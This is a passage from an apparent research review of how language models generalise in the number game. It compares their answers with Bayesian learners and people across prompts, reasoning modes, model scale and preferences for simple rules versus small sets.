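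Changing how the prompt describes the choice of examples could show whether a model rejects larger numbers because of the size principle or because it fails to extrapolate. Suppose the model is told that a user tried random numbers between 1 and 30, and that the program accepted 10, 20 and 30. The absence of larger examples then gives no information about where the rule stops. A model that had rejected 90 because of strong sampling should now be more likely to accept it. If a model still rejects 90 while naming "multiples of 10" as the rule, it has trouble applying the rule beyond the numbers it has seen.

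## How do prompt wording, reasoning and model scale change the breadth of generalisation?

Breadth of generalisation is how many unseen items a learner accepts as members of the concept. In language models, it can change a great deal with the wording of the question. Padmanabhan and colleagues tested the same five models with two prompts besides the plain one. The knowledge prompt first lists the properties of every example and of the item being judged. The chain-of-thought prompt starts with a few worked examples that include the reasoning behind each answer. The table shows how often each model answered yes.

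| Model | Numbers: plain | Numbers: knowledge | Numbers: chain of thought | Cities: plain | Cities: knowledge | Cities: chain of thought |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 52% | 79% | 78% | 40% | 48% | 46% |
| Llama-3-8B | 85% | 23% | 59% | 76% | 30% | 98% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42% | 68% | 12% | 56% | 67% | 44% |
| GPT-3.5 | 4% | 7% | 38% | 42% | 6% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 25% | 11% | 85% | 30% | 21% |

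For comparison, people said yes to 24% of the number queries. The Bayesian model's rate of yes answers was 12% on numbers and 23% on cities. Neither new prompt moved all the models' rates in the same direction. On numbers, the knowledge prompt cut Llama's rate from 85% to 23% but raised Gemma's from 42% to 68%.

### Listing the properties of each number

The knowledge prompt lists properties of each number before asking the usual question, with an instruction to answer only yes or no. Suppose the program has produced 64 and 96, and the question is whether it will also produce 49. The prompt describes 64 as even, a square, a cube, a number ending in 4, divisible by 4 and 8, and a power of 2, 4 and 8. It describes 96 as even, ending in 6, and divisible by 3, 4, 6, 8 and 12. It describes 49 as odd, a square, ending in 9, divisible by 7 and a power of 7. All of these properties come from the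 33 rules also used to score the answers.

With this prompt, GPT-4o's answers on numbers closely followed people's. It favoured the smallest hypothesis more strongly as it saw more examples, and its F1 against that hypothesis also rose. The other models' results were less consistent. GPT-3.5 strongly favoured the smallest hypothesis, but its F1 rose only a little on numbers and not at all on cities. Llama and Mistral improved mainly on cities, and Gemma showed no clear pattern.

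GPT-3.5's combination of results is what we would expect from a model that hardly generalises. It accepted only 7% of the numbers and 6% of the cities. A set this small can match the smallest hypothesis better than any other and still match it poorly. For example, a model that accepts 30 of the 500 cities can score at most 0.41 against a hypothesis with 115 members.

Llama's yes-rate on numbers was 23%, almost the same as people's, but its preference for the smallest hypothesis was still weak. A model can therefore match people's breadth on average and still accept the wrong numbers, or fail to adjust its breadth to the examples.

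Llama and Mistral did better on cities than on numbers, which is a little surprising because the prompt supplied the facts about numbers that they lacked. The form of the property lists may have mattered. Every city has five properties of the same kinds (east or west, north or south, tropical or temperate, its continent, and its country's level of development) and at most three others, so a model can compare two cities point by point. The lists for numbers vary much more, from three properties for 53 to nine for 64.

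### An existing preference or a hint?

Padmanabhan and colleagues think the models need access to the hypotheses before they can prefer small ones. They point out that the Bayesian model has the same advantage, since researchers give it a list of hypotheses in advance. If they are right, the knowledge prompt lets GPT-4o apply a preference it already had.

But a prompt that lists properties also makes it easy for a model to compare the lists without considering how many numbers have each property. For example, 64 and 96 are both divisible by 2, 4 and 8. How many numbers the model accepts then depends on how strictly it compares the lists.

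| The model accepts a number if it shares | Numbers accepted |
| --- | --- |
| Any property with either example | 70 |
| At least one of the three properties that the examples share | 50 |
| At least two of the three | 25 |
| All three | 12 |

The loosest version accepts 49, because 49 and 64 are both squares. Gemma and Mistral may have answered yes more often with the knowledge prompt because they matched loosely, and Llama and GPT-4o less often because they matched more strictly.

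Strict matching can also produce the pattern that the researchers count as sensitivity to suspicious coincidences. The number 2 is even, prime, a power of 2 and a number ending in 2, and no other number has all four properties. Given 2 as the only example, a strict matcher would accept only 2, which gives an F1 of 0.25 against "powers of 2". If the next example is 16, the only shared properties are "even" and "power of 2". The matcher now accepts 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, and its F1 rises to 0.92. It matches the smallest hypothesis better than before, even though it never used size and now accepts more numbers.

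GPT-4o accepted too many numbers to have been matching strictly. A strict matcher never accepts more numbers than the smallest hypothesis contains. The Bayesian model almost always favoured that hypothesis and accepted numbers only 12% of the time, compared with 25% for GPT-4o. A somewhat looser matcher could reach 25%, so the results don't rule out matching in general.

A better test would use two queries that share equally many properties with the examples. Three of the rules fit the examples 33, 63 and 93: "odd numbers", "multiples of 3" and "numbers ending in 3". The number 43 is odd and ends in 3, while 39 is odd and a multiple of 3, so each shares two of the three properties. A model that only counts shared properties would treat 43 and 39 alike. But "numbers ending in 3" has 10 members and "multiples of 3" has 33, so with equal priors, strong sampling gives 43 a 0.97 probability of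 belonging to the concept and 39 a probability of 0.03.

Even this test would need to compare different numbers of examples, since a model might simply give last digits more weight. To separate the effect of size from such a bias, a researcher could add examples that leave the list of shared properties unchanged, such as 3 in this case. The gap between 43 and 39 should then widen for a learner that follows the size principle and stay the same for a matcher with a fixed bias towards last digits.

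The prompts also differ in their instructions. In the templates Padmanabhan and colleagues print, only the knowledge prompt tells the model to answer only yes or no. In the plain condition, the researchers counted evasive replies as no, so this instruction alone could have changed some yes-rates. It probably made little difference to GPT-3.5 on numbers, where its yes-rate rose only from 4% to 7%. Another useful control would be a prompt that says the program follows a rule but lists no properties, which would show whether models need the lists or only a reminder to look for a rule.

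### Telling the model how the examples were chosen

None of these prompts describe how the program picked its numbers. A search found no studies that tested whether telling language models how the examples were chosen changes their guesses. This gap matters because the size principle is justified only if the examples were drawn from the concept.

In related work, Ouyang and Frank (2017), in *Pedagogical learning*, note that people learn most from a teacher's examples when they know that someone chose the examples to teach them. To study how people teach a complex concept, Ouyang and Frank asked participants to convey regular expressions (patterns that describe sets of text strings) through example strings. The examples formed informative clusters. In a proof of concept, a learning program performed better when it included a model of how people teach.

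Examples chosen by a teacher can justify an even stronger preference for small concepts than random draws do. Suppose a teacher wants to convey either "powers of 2" or "even numbers" with three examples. The probability that the teacher chooses a given set is proportional to the posterior probability that the set would give the right concept, for a learner who assumes the examples were drawn at random from the concept. A teacher of "even numbers" would then almost never choose 2, 16 and 4, because they would mislead the learner, whereas including a number such as 12 or 50 would rule out "powers of 2".

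The examples 2, 16 and 4 favour "powers of 2" by a factor of 364 if they were drawn at random, and by a factor of about 133,000 if this teacher chose them. With equal priors, the probability that 12 belongs to the concept is therefore about 1 in 133,000 if the teacher chose the examples, 1 in 365 if the program drew them at random from the concept, and 1 in 2 if a user tried random numbers and the program accepted them. Briefly describing each of these three situations in the prompt would be enough to test whether a model's answers follow the same order.

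It would also help to compare examples that a model chooses with examples that it receives. *FalsifyBench* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) adapts the psychologist Peter Wason's 2-4-6 task, in which people learn that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 fit a hidden rule and propose other triples to find it. In *FalsifyBench*, language models look for a hidden semantic property by proposing examples and receiving feedback.

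When a model chooses its own examples in a game like this, a run of positive answers isn't evidence for a small concept. If the model suspects that the property is "dogs" and proposes five breeds of dog, it will receive five positive answers even if the property is "animals". It isn't a suspicious coincidence that all five are dogs, because the model picked them. A model that treated them as random draws from the concept would settle on too narrow a rule. If the game had drawn the same five breeds at random from the concept, "dogs" would be the better guess. Bertolazzi and colleagues designed their benchmark to study how models test hypotheses, but researchers could also use it to compare how models generalise from examples they choose and from examples drawn at random.

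### Worked examples and the order of the answer

The chain-of-thought prompt for numbers contains two worked examples, both with a question about 24. In the first, the program has produced 36, 21, 75 and 84, and the answer is yes because it seems to be producing multiples of 3. In the second, it has produced 3, 17, 25 and 39, and the answer is no because the numbers seem to be odd.

These examples show the model that it should name one specific rule and check the new number against it. Only one of the 33 rules fits each set, so the examples don't show the model how to choose between a small and a large rule.

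The city version does demonstrate that choice. In one worked example, the program has produced Beijing, Riyadh, Karachi and Phnom Penh, and the answer for Madrid is no because the cities seem to be in Asia. All four cities and Madrid are also in the northern hemisphere, so the answer favours the smaller set. Another worked example rejects Dhaka because Houston, Adelaide, Paris and Busan are cities in developed countries. The larger category "temperate latitudes" also fits those four cities and would have included Dhaka, which is just north of the tropics. A model that narrows its guesses after reading these examples may simply be imitating them.

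Another problem is that every worked answer begins with yes or no, followed by the reason. A model that copies this format answers before it writes any reasoning, so the written reason can't affect the answer. The results are therefore better evidence about the effect of worked examples than about the effect of reasoning.

With this prompt, as with the knowledge prompt, GPT-4o favoured small hypotheses more strongly when it had more examples, but its guesses were narrower. It said yes to 11% of the numbers and 21% of the cities, close to the Bayesian model's 12% and 23%, whereas with the knowledge prompt its rate on numbers was close to people's. This prompt contained no lists of properties, so the number results are some evidence that GPT-4o didn't need them to narrow its guesses. However, the worked examples still pointed it towards mathematical rules.

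For the other models, the chain-of-thought prompt was often less effective than the knowledge prompt. On numbers, Llama and Mistral did no better with it than with the plain prompt, and no better than the random baseline. Padmanabhan and colleagues suggest that these models had learned too little about the numbers to benefit. That is plausible for numbers, but Llama also accepted 98% of the cities with this prompt, although it had learned most of their properties. The scoring may have inflated this figure, because the researchers searched the replies for the word "yes". A reply that first answered no and then ran on into invented questions and answers could count as yes.

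### Thinking modes and the weight of the prior

Many newer models have a thinking mode, in which they write out long reasoning before they answer. *Hypothesis generation and updating in large language models* (May 2026) reports that this mode makes models rely more on their priors. This could make their guesses broader or narrower, depending on which hypotheses the prior favours, since a strong enough prior can outweigh the size principle.

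We can see this by giving each part of Bayes' rule an adjustable weight:

p(h | X) ∝ p(X | h)^a × p(h)^b

When a and b are both 1, this is the ordinary rule. Raising b increases the prior's relative influence, and so does lowering a, because it gives the likelihood less weight. The table shows the resulting probability that 12 belongs to the concept after the examples 2, 16 and 4, when the only hypotheses are "powers of 2" and "even numbers".

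| Prior | Ordinary rule | Prior counts double (b = 2) | Likelihood counts half (a = 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Even numbers" ten times as probable | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| "Powers of 2" ten times as probable | 0.0003 | 0.00003 | 0.005 |

Doubling the weight of the prior makes the guesses broader if the prior favours "even numbers" and narrower if it favours "powers of 2", but it doesn't change how much each new example counts. Halving the weight of the likelihood makes the guesses broader with both priors. It also weakens the size principle, because each new power of 2 multiplies the odds of "powers of 2" over "even numbers" by 2.7 instead of 7.1. To tell the two changes apart, researchers would have to vary the number of examples and compare how much each added example shifts these odds with thinking on and off.

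Bazigaran and Sohn describe o1-mini as relying heavily on maximum likelihood, which ignores the prior. This seems to be the opposite conclusion about reasoning models, but the two findings don't necessarily conflict. Bazigaran and Sohn compared o1-mini with people and with other models, so their results don't show how o1-mini would have answered without reasoning. A comparison that only switches a thinking mode on or off would better isolate the effect of reasoning.

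Reasoning might also affect how a model turns its beliefs into answers. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) compared people and a wide range of language models with near-optimal strategies for gathering and using evidence. Extended reasoning greatly improved the models' inferences and made their beliefs change over time more like people's, but it only modestly improved their choice of which evidence to gather. In a fitted model of the decision process, reasoning changed both how evidence accumulated and how beliefs led to choices.

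Both kinds of change matter for the number game. For instance, if reasoning made a model more likely to answer yes in general, the model would generalise more broadly even if the probability it assigned to each hypothesis stayed the same.

Reasoning can also add hypotheses that the model didn't start with. In their version of 20 Questions, Filbry and colleagues first asked the models for up to 50 candidate animals. As the game went on, the models proposed new candidates that fitted the answers so far, and the researchers removed those that no longer fitted. They note that this departs from strict Bayesian updating, in which a hypothesis that starts with a probability of 0 stays at 0. Something similar could happen when a model reasons about 2, 16 and 4. It may start with only "even numbers" and generate "powers of 2" partway through. Its guesses would then narrow abruptly because of the new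 hypothesis, even if it still weighed hypotheses in the same way.

### Larger models

GPT-4o benefited most from the two prompts. Larger models may follow the size principle more readily once they have some guidance, but the comparison with the three small models, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters, can't isolate the effect of size. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, and the models come from different developers with different training data and methods. The small models also had much less knowledge of the properties of numbers than GPT-4o. Size didn't predict the results among the small models either, since Gemma-2-9B, the largest, showed no clear pattern with the knowledge prompt, whereas Llama and Mistral at least improved on cities.

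Comparing models of different sizes within the same family avoids some of these problems. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, did this for five families of models that had not been trained to follow instructions. They measured whether a model's probabilities change with new evidence in the way its other probabilities imply, and did not use the number game.

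In one of their examples, the text is about literature and continues with "My favourite author is", followed by either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen. The evidence is the sentence "I prefer reading social observers." The researchers measured three probabilities in separate texts: that of each author before the evidence (the prior), that of the evidence after each author (the likelihood), and that of each author after the evidence (the posterior). For two options c₁ and c₂ and evidence x, Bayes' rule requires these two quantities to be equal:

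expected update = log [p(x | c₁) / p(x | c₂)]

observed update = log [p(c₁ | x) / p(c₂ | x)] − log [p(c₁) / p(c₂)]

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) is the correlation between the two across 6,460 combinations of options, evidence and preceding conversation. GPT-4o wrote the material, which covered ten categories. In every family, the larger of the two models in the table had the higher coefficient:

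| Family | Parameters (billions) | BCC | Size of observed updates relative to expected ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falcon 3 | 1.7 and 10.3 | 0.59 and 0.69 | 0.30 and 0.35 |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 and 8.0 | 0.66 and 0.74 | 0.38 and 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 and 14.8 | 0.67 and 0.74 | 0.39 and 0.48 |
| GPT-2 | 0.14 and 1.6 | 0.48 and 0.60 | 0.35 and 0.33 |
| Pythia | 0.21 and 12.0 | 0.51 and 0.68 | 0.34 and 0.40 |

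Across all the models tested, the coefficient had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. However, the 1.2-billion-parameter Llama model scored higher than the 1.6-billion-parameter GPT-2 model, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored higher than the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, so size was not the only influence. Newer training data and methods probably explain some of these differences.

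The last column of the table is the slope of a line fitted to the observed and expected updates. It would be 1 for an exact Bayesian learner, but all the models updated too little. The BCC doesn't reflect this because it is a correlation, so a model that always made half of each expected update would still have a BCC of 1. If a model weakened its updates in the number game as much as the larger Qwen model did here, a likelihood ratio of 364 would count as only about 17, and the probability that 12 belongs to the concept would be 0.06 instead of 0.003. Noise in the measured likelihoods flattens the fitted line, so the true shortfall may be smaller.

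Even a perfect BCC would not show that a model follows the size principle, because the expected updates come from the model's own likelihoods, which need not depend on the size of a concept. Suppose a model assigns the list "2, 16, 4" the same probability under a program that produces powers of 2 as under one that produces even numbers. A coherent update would then leave the odds between the two rules unchanged, and the model would behave as if it assumed weak sampling. The size principle requires a likelihood of 1/|h|^n as well as a coherent update. Researchers could measure the likelihood directly by naming a rule in the prompt and recording the probability the model assigns to each list of numbers.

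Larger models might do better partly because they know more. A model has to know something about Jane Austen to connect her with social observers, in either direction. Predicting coin flips requires hardly any knowledge, and in the experiments by Gupta and colleagues, the largest Pythia model was mostly slightly worse at it than the smaller ones. In the wind-tunnel experiments by Dalal and colleagues, making the network larger barely helped when it couldn't detect the narrow class. So larger models may be better at recognising which hypotheses the evidence supports without being better at weighing those hypotheses by their size.

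Imran and colleagues advise caution about extrapolating their results to models with more than 14 billion parameters or further training, which include nearly every model people use today. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues found no improvement in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Imran and colleagues suspect that the results differ because the earlier study's measure was based on the size of errors, which may penalise confident models.

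*CogGym* has the broadest evidence on model size for newer models, though it measures how closely their answers match people's, not whether they follow the size principle. Its 50 models date from April 2024 to April 2026. Among the open-weight models, whose parameters are public, larger ones were closer to people on text experiments (a correlation of 0.81). Larger models also tend to be newer, but with size held constant, a later release date made no reliable difference on text (p = .64). The analysis didn't separate the effect of size from the effects of developer or training method.

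Large models may also have read about the number game, which has been in the psychology literature since 1999. To check for such familiarity, *CogGym* gave models the materials of published experiments and asked for the title of the paper behind them. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title in 29 of 175 cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 5. When a model's guess was closer to the right title, its answers to the experiment were not reliably closer to people's. This suggests that familiarity had little effect on the average results, but a famous task like the number game could still be an exception, so city sets or newly invented categories would be safer tests of the latest models.

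## Is a preference for simple rules the same as a preference for small sets?

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Researchers use the name for at least two preferences, which can conflict. One is for rules with short descriptions. A learner can have this preference before seeing any examples, so in Bayes' rule it belongs to the prior. The other is the size principle, a preference for rules that cover few items, which comes from the likelihood. A rule's length does not determine how many items it covers, so a model may have either preference without the other.

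### Three rules for the same examples

Suppose a program produces 2, 16, 4 and 8. The rule "even numbers" fits all four and is simple, but it covers a large set. "Powers of 2" is a little more complicated and covers a much smaller set. "Powers of 2 except 32" has the longest description and covers the smallest set, with six members.

We can include simplicity in the calculation by penalizing complex rules. We count "even numbers" as one part, "powers of 2" as two, and "powers of 2 except 32" as four, because the exception adds an "and" and a "not 32". Each extra part divides a rule's prior probability by ten. These values are arbitrary, but any similar penalty gives the same pattern. The table compares a learner that uses only this prior (and assumes weak sampling), one that uses only size (and gives the rules equal priors), and one that uses both.

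| Learner | Examples | Even numbers | Powers of 2 | Powers of 2 except 32 | Probability of 12 | Probability of 32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simplicity only | One | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.91 | 0.999 |
| Simplicity only | Four | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.91 | 0.999 |
| Size only | One | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.49 |
| Size only | Four | 0.0001 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.0001 | 0.35 |
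| Both | One | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.005 | 0.58 | 0.995 |
| Both | Four | 0.004 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.98 |

Only the learner that uses both preferences behaves sensibly. It starts out leaning towards "even numbers", switches to "powers of 2", and gives hardly any weight to the rule with the exception. The learner that uses only simplicity keeps accepting 12. If the learner uses only size, it ends up doubting that 32 belongs, which is why the size principle needs a prior.

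The two queries also test different preferences. Rejecting 12 more firmly as examples accumulate is a sign of the size principle, while continuing to accept 32 is a sign of a preference for simple rules. Enough examples can outweigh that preference. If the program kept producing powers of 2 but never produced 32, "powers of 2 except 32" would become more probable than "powers of 2" after 30 examples.

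### Boolean complexity

The Boolean complexity of a concept is the length of the shortest logical formula that describes it. Psychologists have known since 2000 that people find concepts with longer formulas harder to learn. Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024), in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, tested whether the same is true of language models.

Their prompts used an invented word, "bnik", for an unknown quantity. One example might be that there are 15 apples, Alice has 10 of them, and she has bnik of the apples. Each prompt contained ten positive and ten negative examples, followed by a question about a new case. A concept's complexity was the number of operators in its shortest formula. The operators were comparisons, multiplication, "and" and "or". "Less than 5" has one operator, "less than half of the total" has two, and "between 5 and 10"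 has three.

Wang and colleagues sampled 18 concepts at each level of complexity from one to five, and gave each model 1,000 prompts per concept. Half of the correct answers were yes, so guessing would score 50%. Between the simplest and the most complex concepts, average accuracy fell from 83% to 66% for Gemma-2-9B and from 90% to 74% for Qwen2-72B. It also fell with complexity for Gemma-2-27B and Qwen2-7B. Newer models have since replaced all four.

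The correlations between complexity and accuracy ranged from −0.85 to −0.96, but they overstate how close the relationship is. They use only the average accuracy at each of the five complexity levels and ignore the variation among the 18 concepts within each level. With only five data points, the correlation for Qwen2-72B narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .065).

A model can also be less accurate on complex concepts without preferring simple ones. It has to locate one boundary to learn "more than 5" and two to learn "between 5 and 10". Twenty examples leave some uncertainty about each boundary, so even a learner that considered every formula equally likely would probably make more mistakes on the second concept.

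### What negative examples do to the size principle

The experiment has even less bearing on the size principle, because its negative examples rule out most of the larger concepts. Suppose a learner in the number game saw ten random numbers that are not powers of 2, each labelled "no". More than 99% of the time, at least one would be even, which would eliminate "even numbers". The learner would then reject 12 under both weak and strong sampling.

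Size can still affect the likelihood of the hypotheses that remain, but in a different way. If the learner knows that each "yes" example came from inside the concept and each "no" example from outside, a pair of examples has a likelihood of

1 / (|h| × (100 − |h|))

This is 1/651 for a set of 7 or a set of 93, compared with 1/2,500 for a set of 50. Balanced examples of this kind favour very large sets as much as very small ones.

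Wang and colleagues also discarded any concept that gave nearly the same answers as a simpler one. "More than 5 but not 7" differs from "more than 5" only at 7, so a model that learned the wrong rule would score almost perfectly. This was reasonable for measuring accuracy, but it would also remove "powers of 2 except 32", the kind of concept that would separate a preference for small sets from a preference for simple rules. To study such a concept, a researcher has to ask specifically about 32.

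Another difficulty is that a formula's measured complexity depends on which operators the language contains. *Complexity of In-Context Concept Learning in Language Models* (Wang, 2025), a master's thesis that extends the study, gives the example of evenness. The formula for "even" is short if the language has an operator for the remainder after division, but otherwise it has to list the numbers one by one.

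If rules can be written only with comparisons, "and" and "or", then "even numbers" from 1 to 100 needs 99 operators, "powers of 2" needs 11 and "powers of 2 except 32" needs 9. The smallest set now has the shortest formula, so a preference for simple rules and a preference for small sets would favour the same rule. A study therefore has to fix its measure of complexity in advance, and ideally check that the measure predicts which rules the model learns easily.

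### Rules of equal size

Comparing rules that cover the same number of cases removes any effect of size. *Uncovering Implicit Bias in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Concept Learning* (Wang, 2025) includes such a comparison, though not by design. It compares concepts of the form "more than p" and "less than p", where p is a proportion of the total. When p is one half, the two concepts have the same number of operators and cover the same number of cases.

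When the models had to learn the concept from examples, in prompts that called it "the desired quantity", they did far better on "more than half". The difference shrank when the prompt stated the concept in plain English. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | More than half, from examples | Less than half, from examples | More than half, stated | Less than half, stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
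| OLMo-2-13B | 77.2 | 41.8 | 84.2 | 77.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 90.6 | 44.2 | 92.2 | 90.2 |
| K2-65B | 92.8 | 78.4 | 94.2 | 92.8 |

Neither size nor the number of operators can explain this gap. Wang suggests that "less than" contains a hidden negation ("not more than"), which would make it the more complex concept. People also take longer to judge statements with "less than". But according to the earlier thesis, adopting this explanation would mean changing the grammar and rerunning the main experiments, and the results might be different.

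The wording may also have contributed. Both OLMo models scored below 50% on "less than half", which is worse than guessing. This could happen if they took "the desired quantity" to mean a large one, regardless of the labels. K2-65B had a gap in the same direction at all five training stages tested in the thesis, so the bias seems fairly persistent in that model.

Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test of simplicity in *In-Context Occam's Razor*. They showed GPT-4 strings of five to seven binary digits, with each string labelled 0 or 1. The simple rule copied the first digit, and the complex rule took the majority of three digits elsewhere in the string. When both rules fitted every example, GPT-4 mostly followed the simple rule in labelling a new string on which the two disagreed. When the examples fitted only the complex rule, its answers agreed more with that rule.

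Each rule assigns a 1 to exactly half of all possible strings, so GPT-4 cannot have been choosing the smaller set. However, the simple rule always copied the first digit, and GPT-4 might pay more attention to that position. Varying the position of the copied digit would help check this. The test also used only 50 prompts per condition, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

### When simplicity comes from the likelihood

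Deora and colleagues also show that a preference for simplicity doesn't always need a prior that favours short descriptions. They trained small transformers on sequences from order-1 random processes, where the next symbol depends only on the one before it, and order-3 processes, where it depends on the previous three. Every order-1 process is a special case of an order-3 process, but the transformers still used the simpler statistics when a sequence came from an order-1 process.

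Both kinds of process were equally common in training, so the prior didn't favour either. For a sequence X of length T with V possible symbols, the likelihood of order s, averaged over all processes of that order, is approximately

log p(X | s) ≈ (best fit at order s) − ½ V^s (V − 1) log T

The last term penalizes the number of adjustable probabilities. With three symbols, an order-1 process has 6 of them and an order-3 process has 54. The penalty arises because the order-3 class spreads its probability over many more patterns, so it gives less to any particular one.

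Here, as in Dalal and colleagues' choice between broad and narrow classes of functions, the classes of possible rules differ in size, whereas in the number game the sets of items that individual rules cover differ in size. With the seven digits in the GPT-4 test, there are 7 rules that copy a digit and 35 that take the majority of three. If a learner divides its prior equally between the two classes, each copying rule starts out five times as probable as each majority rule, though all 42 rules cover the same number of strings.

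The preference also depended on training. Networks trained only on order-3 sequences did not switch to the simpler statistics when given order-1 sequences. So a transformer can learn to prefer the simpler class, but the architecture alone doesn't guarantee it.

### Parsimony in invented worlds

Sun and Saparov (2025) reached a more negative conclusion in *Language Models Do Not Follow Occam's Razor*. Their benchmark, InAbHyD, describes invented worlds in which, for example, rompuses, sarpers and gergits are all kinds of dalpist. Each description leaves out some facts about its world, and the model has to propose hypotheses that explain a set of observations.

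In one problem, Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper and Jerry is a dalpist, and all three are "rainy". The reference answer is that dalpists are rainy. A model could also explain the observations with three separate hypotheses: rompuses are rainy, sarpers are rainy and Jerry is rainy.

Sun and Saparov scored answers in three ways. Weak accuracy requires the hypotheses to explain every observation, and strong accuracy requires them to match the reference answer exactly. The third score, quality, measures parsimony:

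quality = (average uses of each proposed hypothesis) / (average uses of each reference hypothesis)

Each appearance of a hypothesis in the explanation of an observation counts as one use. An answer that leaves any observation unexplained scores 0. In the example, "dalpists are rainy" explains three observations and each of the narrower hypotheses explains one, so the three-part answer has a quality of 1/3.

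The original study tested Llama-3-70B, Gemma-3-27B, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, with 100 problems per condition. The models did well when the hierarchy had one level and only one hypothesis was missing. In problems with several missing hypotheses, adding a second level reduced accuracy from above 80% to below 50% for every model except GPT-4o, although the average number of missing hypotheses rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. With four levels, every model explained all the observations in at least 20% of the problems, but quality and strong accuracy were extremely low.

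A later version of the paper, retitled as a question, added OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.4, which both did better than Llama-3-70B. In small hierarchies, their weak accuracy was often nearly perfect, but their strong accuracy was noticeably lower. Even these models often found a valid explanation that wasn't the simplest.

As a check on the quality score, three people with graduate degrees chose the best of three answers to each of 100 problems. The score agreed with their majority choice 79% of the time, compared with 51% for a rule based on answer length. But they had been instructed to choose the most concise valid answer, which made agreement likely. They also chose among ready-made answers, so their choices don't show how simple people's own hypotheses would be.

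### A broad answer can be the simple one

In the rainy dalpists problem, simplicity and size favour different answers. Suppose there are twelve dalpists: three rompuses, three sarpers, three gergits, and three that belong to no narrower kind, including Jerry. The simpler answer, "Dalpists are rainy", covers all twelve, while the three-part answer covers seven. If someone had drawn the three observations at random from the rainy individuals, the size principle would favour the three-part answer by a factor of (12/7)³, or about 5.

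That is not enough to overcome a reasonable preference for simplicity. If each extra hypothesis makes an answer ten times less probable, the single hypothesis starts out 100 times as probable as the three-part answer and is still about 20 times as probable after three observations. After nine observations within the same seven individuals, the three-part answer would be ahead, but InAbHyD would still mark it as inferior.

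The benchmark deliberately leaves out size. Its Bayesian justification assumes weak sampling, where the likelihood is either 1 or 0, so the preference for economical answers comes entirely from a prior that favours fewer assumptions. Sun and Saparov also use about three observations for each missing hypothesis, so their results can't show whether models become more likely to choose a narrow explanation as evidence accumulates.

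Some of the models' errors help to distinguish the two preferences. In one problem, all dropants are gompers, and a model proposed both "every gomper is rainy" and "every dropant is rainy". The second hypothesis makes the answer longer without changing which individuals it covers, so this is a failure of simplicity alone. In another problem, a model repeated the observation "Shirley is a borpin" instead of proposing that every member of a larger group is a borpin, much as o1-mini accepted only the number it had seen. The repeated observation covers a smaller set, but the error may reflect a failure to generalise more than a preference for small sets.

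The results may also reflect how hard it is to find the economical explanation. This is supported by tests on hierarchies with three and four levels, where eight worked examples from equally large hierarchies improved quality and strong accuracy, while examples from one-level hierarchies made little difference. Models might respond differently if asked to choose between the two explanations, since *Hypothesis generation and updating in large language models* (May 2026) found that models state simpler hypotheses than they select.

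### How to separate the two

A task that separates size from simplicity needs positive examples that fit several rules, and new items that those rules classify differently. It also needs pairs of rules that differ in set size but not in simplicity, or in simplicity but not in set size.

"Multiples of 3" and "multiples of 9" have descriptions of the same form, but from 1 to 100 there are 33 multiples of 3 and only 11 multiples of 9. Both rules fit the examples 18, 45, 72 and 90. With equal priors and strong sampling, the probability that 12 belongs to the concept falls from 0.25 after the first example to 0.01 after the fourth. A preference for short descriptions predicts no change.

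"Even numbers" is a simpler rule than "numbers whose tens digit is even", but each has 50 members between 1 and 100 (counting the tens digit of single-digit numbers as 0). Both rules fit 2, 24, 46 and 68, while 12 fits only the first and 21 only the second. The size principle gives no reason to prefer 12 to 21 after any number of such examples, so a consistent preference for 12 would have to come from the prior. That prior might reflect familiarity as well as simplicity, since people write about even numbers far more often.

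If the model is told that a user picked the examples without knowing the rule, the probability of 12 should no longer drop in the first comparison, but the model should still prefer 12 to 21 in the second.

The distinction also matters when a model seems not to follow the size principle, because a strong preference for simple rules can hide the principle when there are only a few examples. After 93 alone, for instance, size favours "numbers ending in 3" over "odd numbers" by a factor of 5, so a learner that starts out considering "odd numbers" ten times as probable still prefers "odd numbers". But a preference for simplicity can hardly explain why GPT-4o, given the plain prompt, did not strongly favour "numbers ending in 3" after 93, 43, 83 and 53. If it was weighing both rules by size, it would have to have started out considering "odd numbers" hundreds of times as probable.

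## How do language models compare with Bayesian program-induction models?

The Bayesian learners described so far start with a complete list of hypotheses, whereas a person who sees 2, 16 and 4 first has to think of "powers of 2". Program-induction models include this step. Their hypotheses are small programs, or sentences that a computer can turn into programs, and the learner searches for ones that explain the examples. The prior favours short or natural hypotheses, and the likelihood measures how well each one fits the examples.

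In recent Bayesian program-induction models, a language model does much of the search for candidate programs. These hybrids often predict people's answers better than a language model alone, but we can't tell from this which part of the hybrid produces the preference for small sets.

### Hypotheses as programs

A program-induction model needs a language for its hypotheses. In *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, Ellis (2023) gave DreamCoder, an existing system, a language for the number game. The language contains squares, single numbers, intervals, multiples and powers, plus intersection and union for combining sets. "Even numbers below 30" is then the intersection of the multiples of 2 and the interval from 1 to 29.

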